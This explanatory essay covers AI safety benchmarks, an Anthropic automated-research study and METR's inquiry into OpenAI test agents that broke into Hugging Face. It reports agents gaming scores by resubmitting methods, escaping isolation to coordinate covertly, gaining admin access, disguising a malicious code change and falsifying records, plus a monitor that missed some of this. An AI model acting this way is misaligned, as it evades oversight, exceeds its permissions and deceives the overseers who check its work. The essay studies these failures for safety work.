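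A property can correlate strongly with ability and still matter. Someone who asks a model for medical advice is safer if it avoids common misconceptions, whatever the reason. But when a benchmark correlates strongly with ability, a better score is poor evidence that safety researchers achieved anything that larger models wouldn't have achieved anyway. A weak correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also correlate weakly with ability. They also conclude that theoretical work on alignment is counterproductive, which goes too far because the correlations only concern benchmarks.

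Later results complicate the picture. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. The link between ability and misbehavior weakened when the study included more models. Among models from the same company, the correlation between ability and safety averaged −0.14 on one measure and 0.26 on another. After the study adjusted for ability, a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the differences in rank on the first measure and more than half on the second. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety in ways that some benchmarks can detect.

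The same study checked whether agent benchmarks predicted how often jailbreaks would succeed in a separate test. AgentHarm was the best predictor, but results were missing for two models, so there may be no real link. Two other benchmarks showed no significant link. Statisticians run a similar check on surrogate endpoints, but this one was small and compared the benchmarks with another test rather than with harm in actual use.

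*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a different problem in a study of 56 benchmarks. Those said to measure the same aspect of safety do not tend to rank models in a similar order, although those said to measure the same ability do. The study does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are poorly designed, because a safety concept may have several separate parts. Honesty under pressure and honesty about uncertainty, for example, could be different traits. Still, a model's rank on one honesty benchmark reveals little about its rank on another, so a developer can choose to report the more flattering one.

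### Automated researchers and ten failures

In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic tried to make its measurements harder to pass by accident. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours, proposing a method, training the model for about half an hour and checking the score.

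The score combined three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the new training had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. If a method left any benchmark unimproved, its score was zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark per failure from them entirely.

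On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they did better than no treatment on almost every failure when another AI system probed the models in open-ended conversations. When agents improved only a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This suggests that several different proxies for one failure are harder to satisfy without fixing the failure than a single proxy is.

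Twenty-eight experienced researchers also submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of that advantage is luck. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges both problems and doesn't treat the result as a direct contest.

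A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent) as cheating. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it probably shares blind spots with the agents, and the 2.4 percent covers only the cheating it recognized.

In a further experiment, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agents had spent 60 hours improving this same score, whereas in the main study the researchers held some tests back. All of these experiments also began with failures that people already knew how to measure, and the agents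 have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

### Independent checks

Anthropic ran that study on its own agents, so outsiders would learn more if someone else repeated it. Independent checks may be rare. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their remaining uncertainty, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four of those were about attacks or robustness.

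With a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite an independent check could plausibly be as high as 28 percent. Navaie classified every paper himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed, and the result supports a code of conduct he was proposing. He presents the ten-paper study as a pilot for one with at least 30 papers and two readers.

The measure also misses replications done after a paper appears, because the paper can't cite them, and a larger sample won't fix this. The image defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018 would have counted as unverified, although outsiders tested them within months. A better study would follow each paper for several years and count who tried to repeat or refute it. Navaie's figure still fairly describes the evidence readers have when a paper first appears, which is often when developers decide whether to use it.

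### An accident inquiry by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, worked with Greenblatt at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out of this work.

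OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They thought it would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out days before the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had earlier described the aim of the attack as stealing the answers to the exercises.

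The investigation also found a precursor event. On June 26, agents had gained administrator access to the same internal software system and were already using it to exchange messages. A breakdown on July 4 led OpenAI to investigate. It paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents that access, and switched to a fresh copy of the system. It let the tests resume on July 7, and by July 8 agents were communicating through the new copy.

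The inquiry resembled an aviation investigation in that outsiders reconstructed events from detailed records and published what they found. But it was much less independent than the National Transportation Safety Board.

| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB after the Washington collision |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | OpenAI | The NTSB |
| Time | Six days on site, with a report six weeks after the attack | About a year |
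| Right to demand evidence | None | Can issue subpoenas |
| Who could remove material from the report | OpenAI, if the material was not public | The NTSB |
| Earlier decisions by the organizations involved | OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope | Included the FAA's refusal to move the helicopter route |

OpenAI did not pay for the work, though it gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of access to its models. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that anything important OpenAI removed is noted in the report. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The NTSB doesn't have this concern because it can investigate without an invitation.

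The investigators also had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. METR found no sign that the model lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records.

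On July 28, before the visits began, METR published a proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and ideally to remove parts of that data and see whether the behavior changed. The August investigators had the records and some staff time, but their inquiry didn't cover the models' training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why so many joined in. The investigators couldn't check this within the inquiry's scope, so they established what the agents did in far more detail than why they were inclined to do it.
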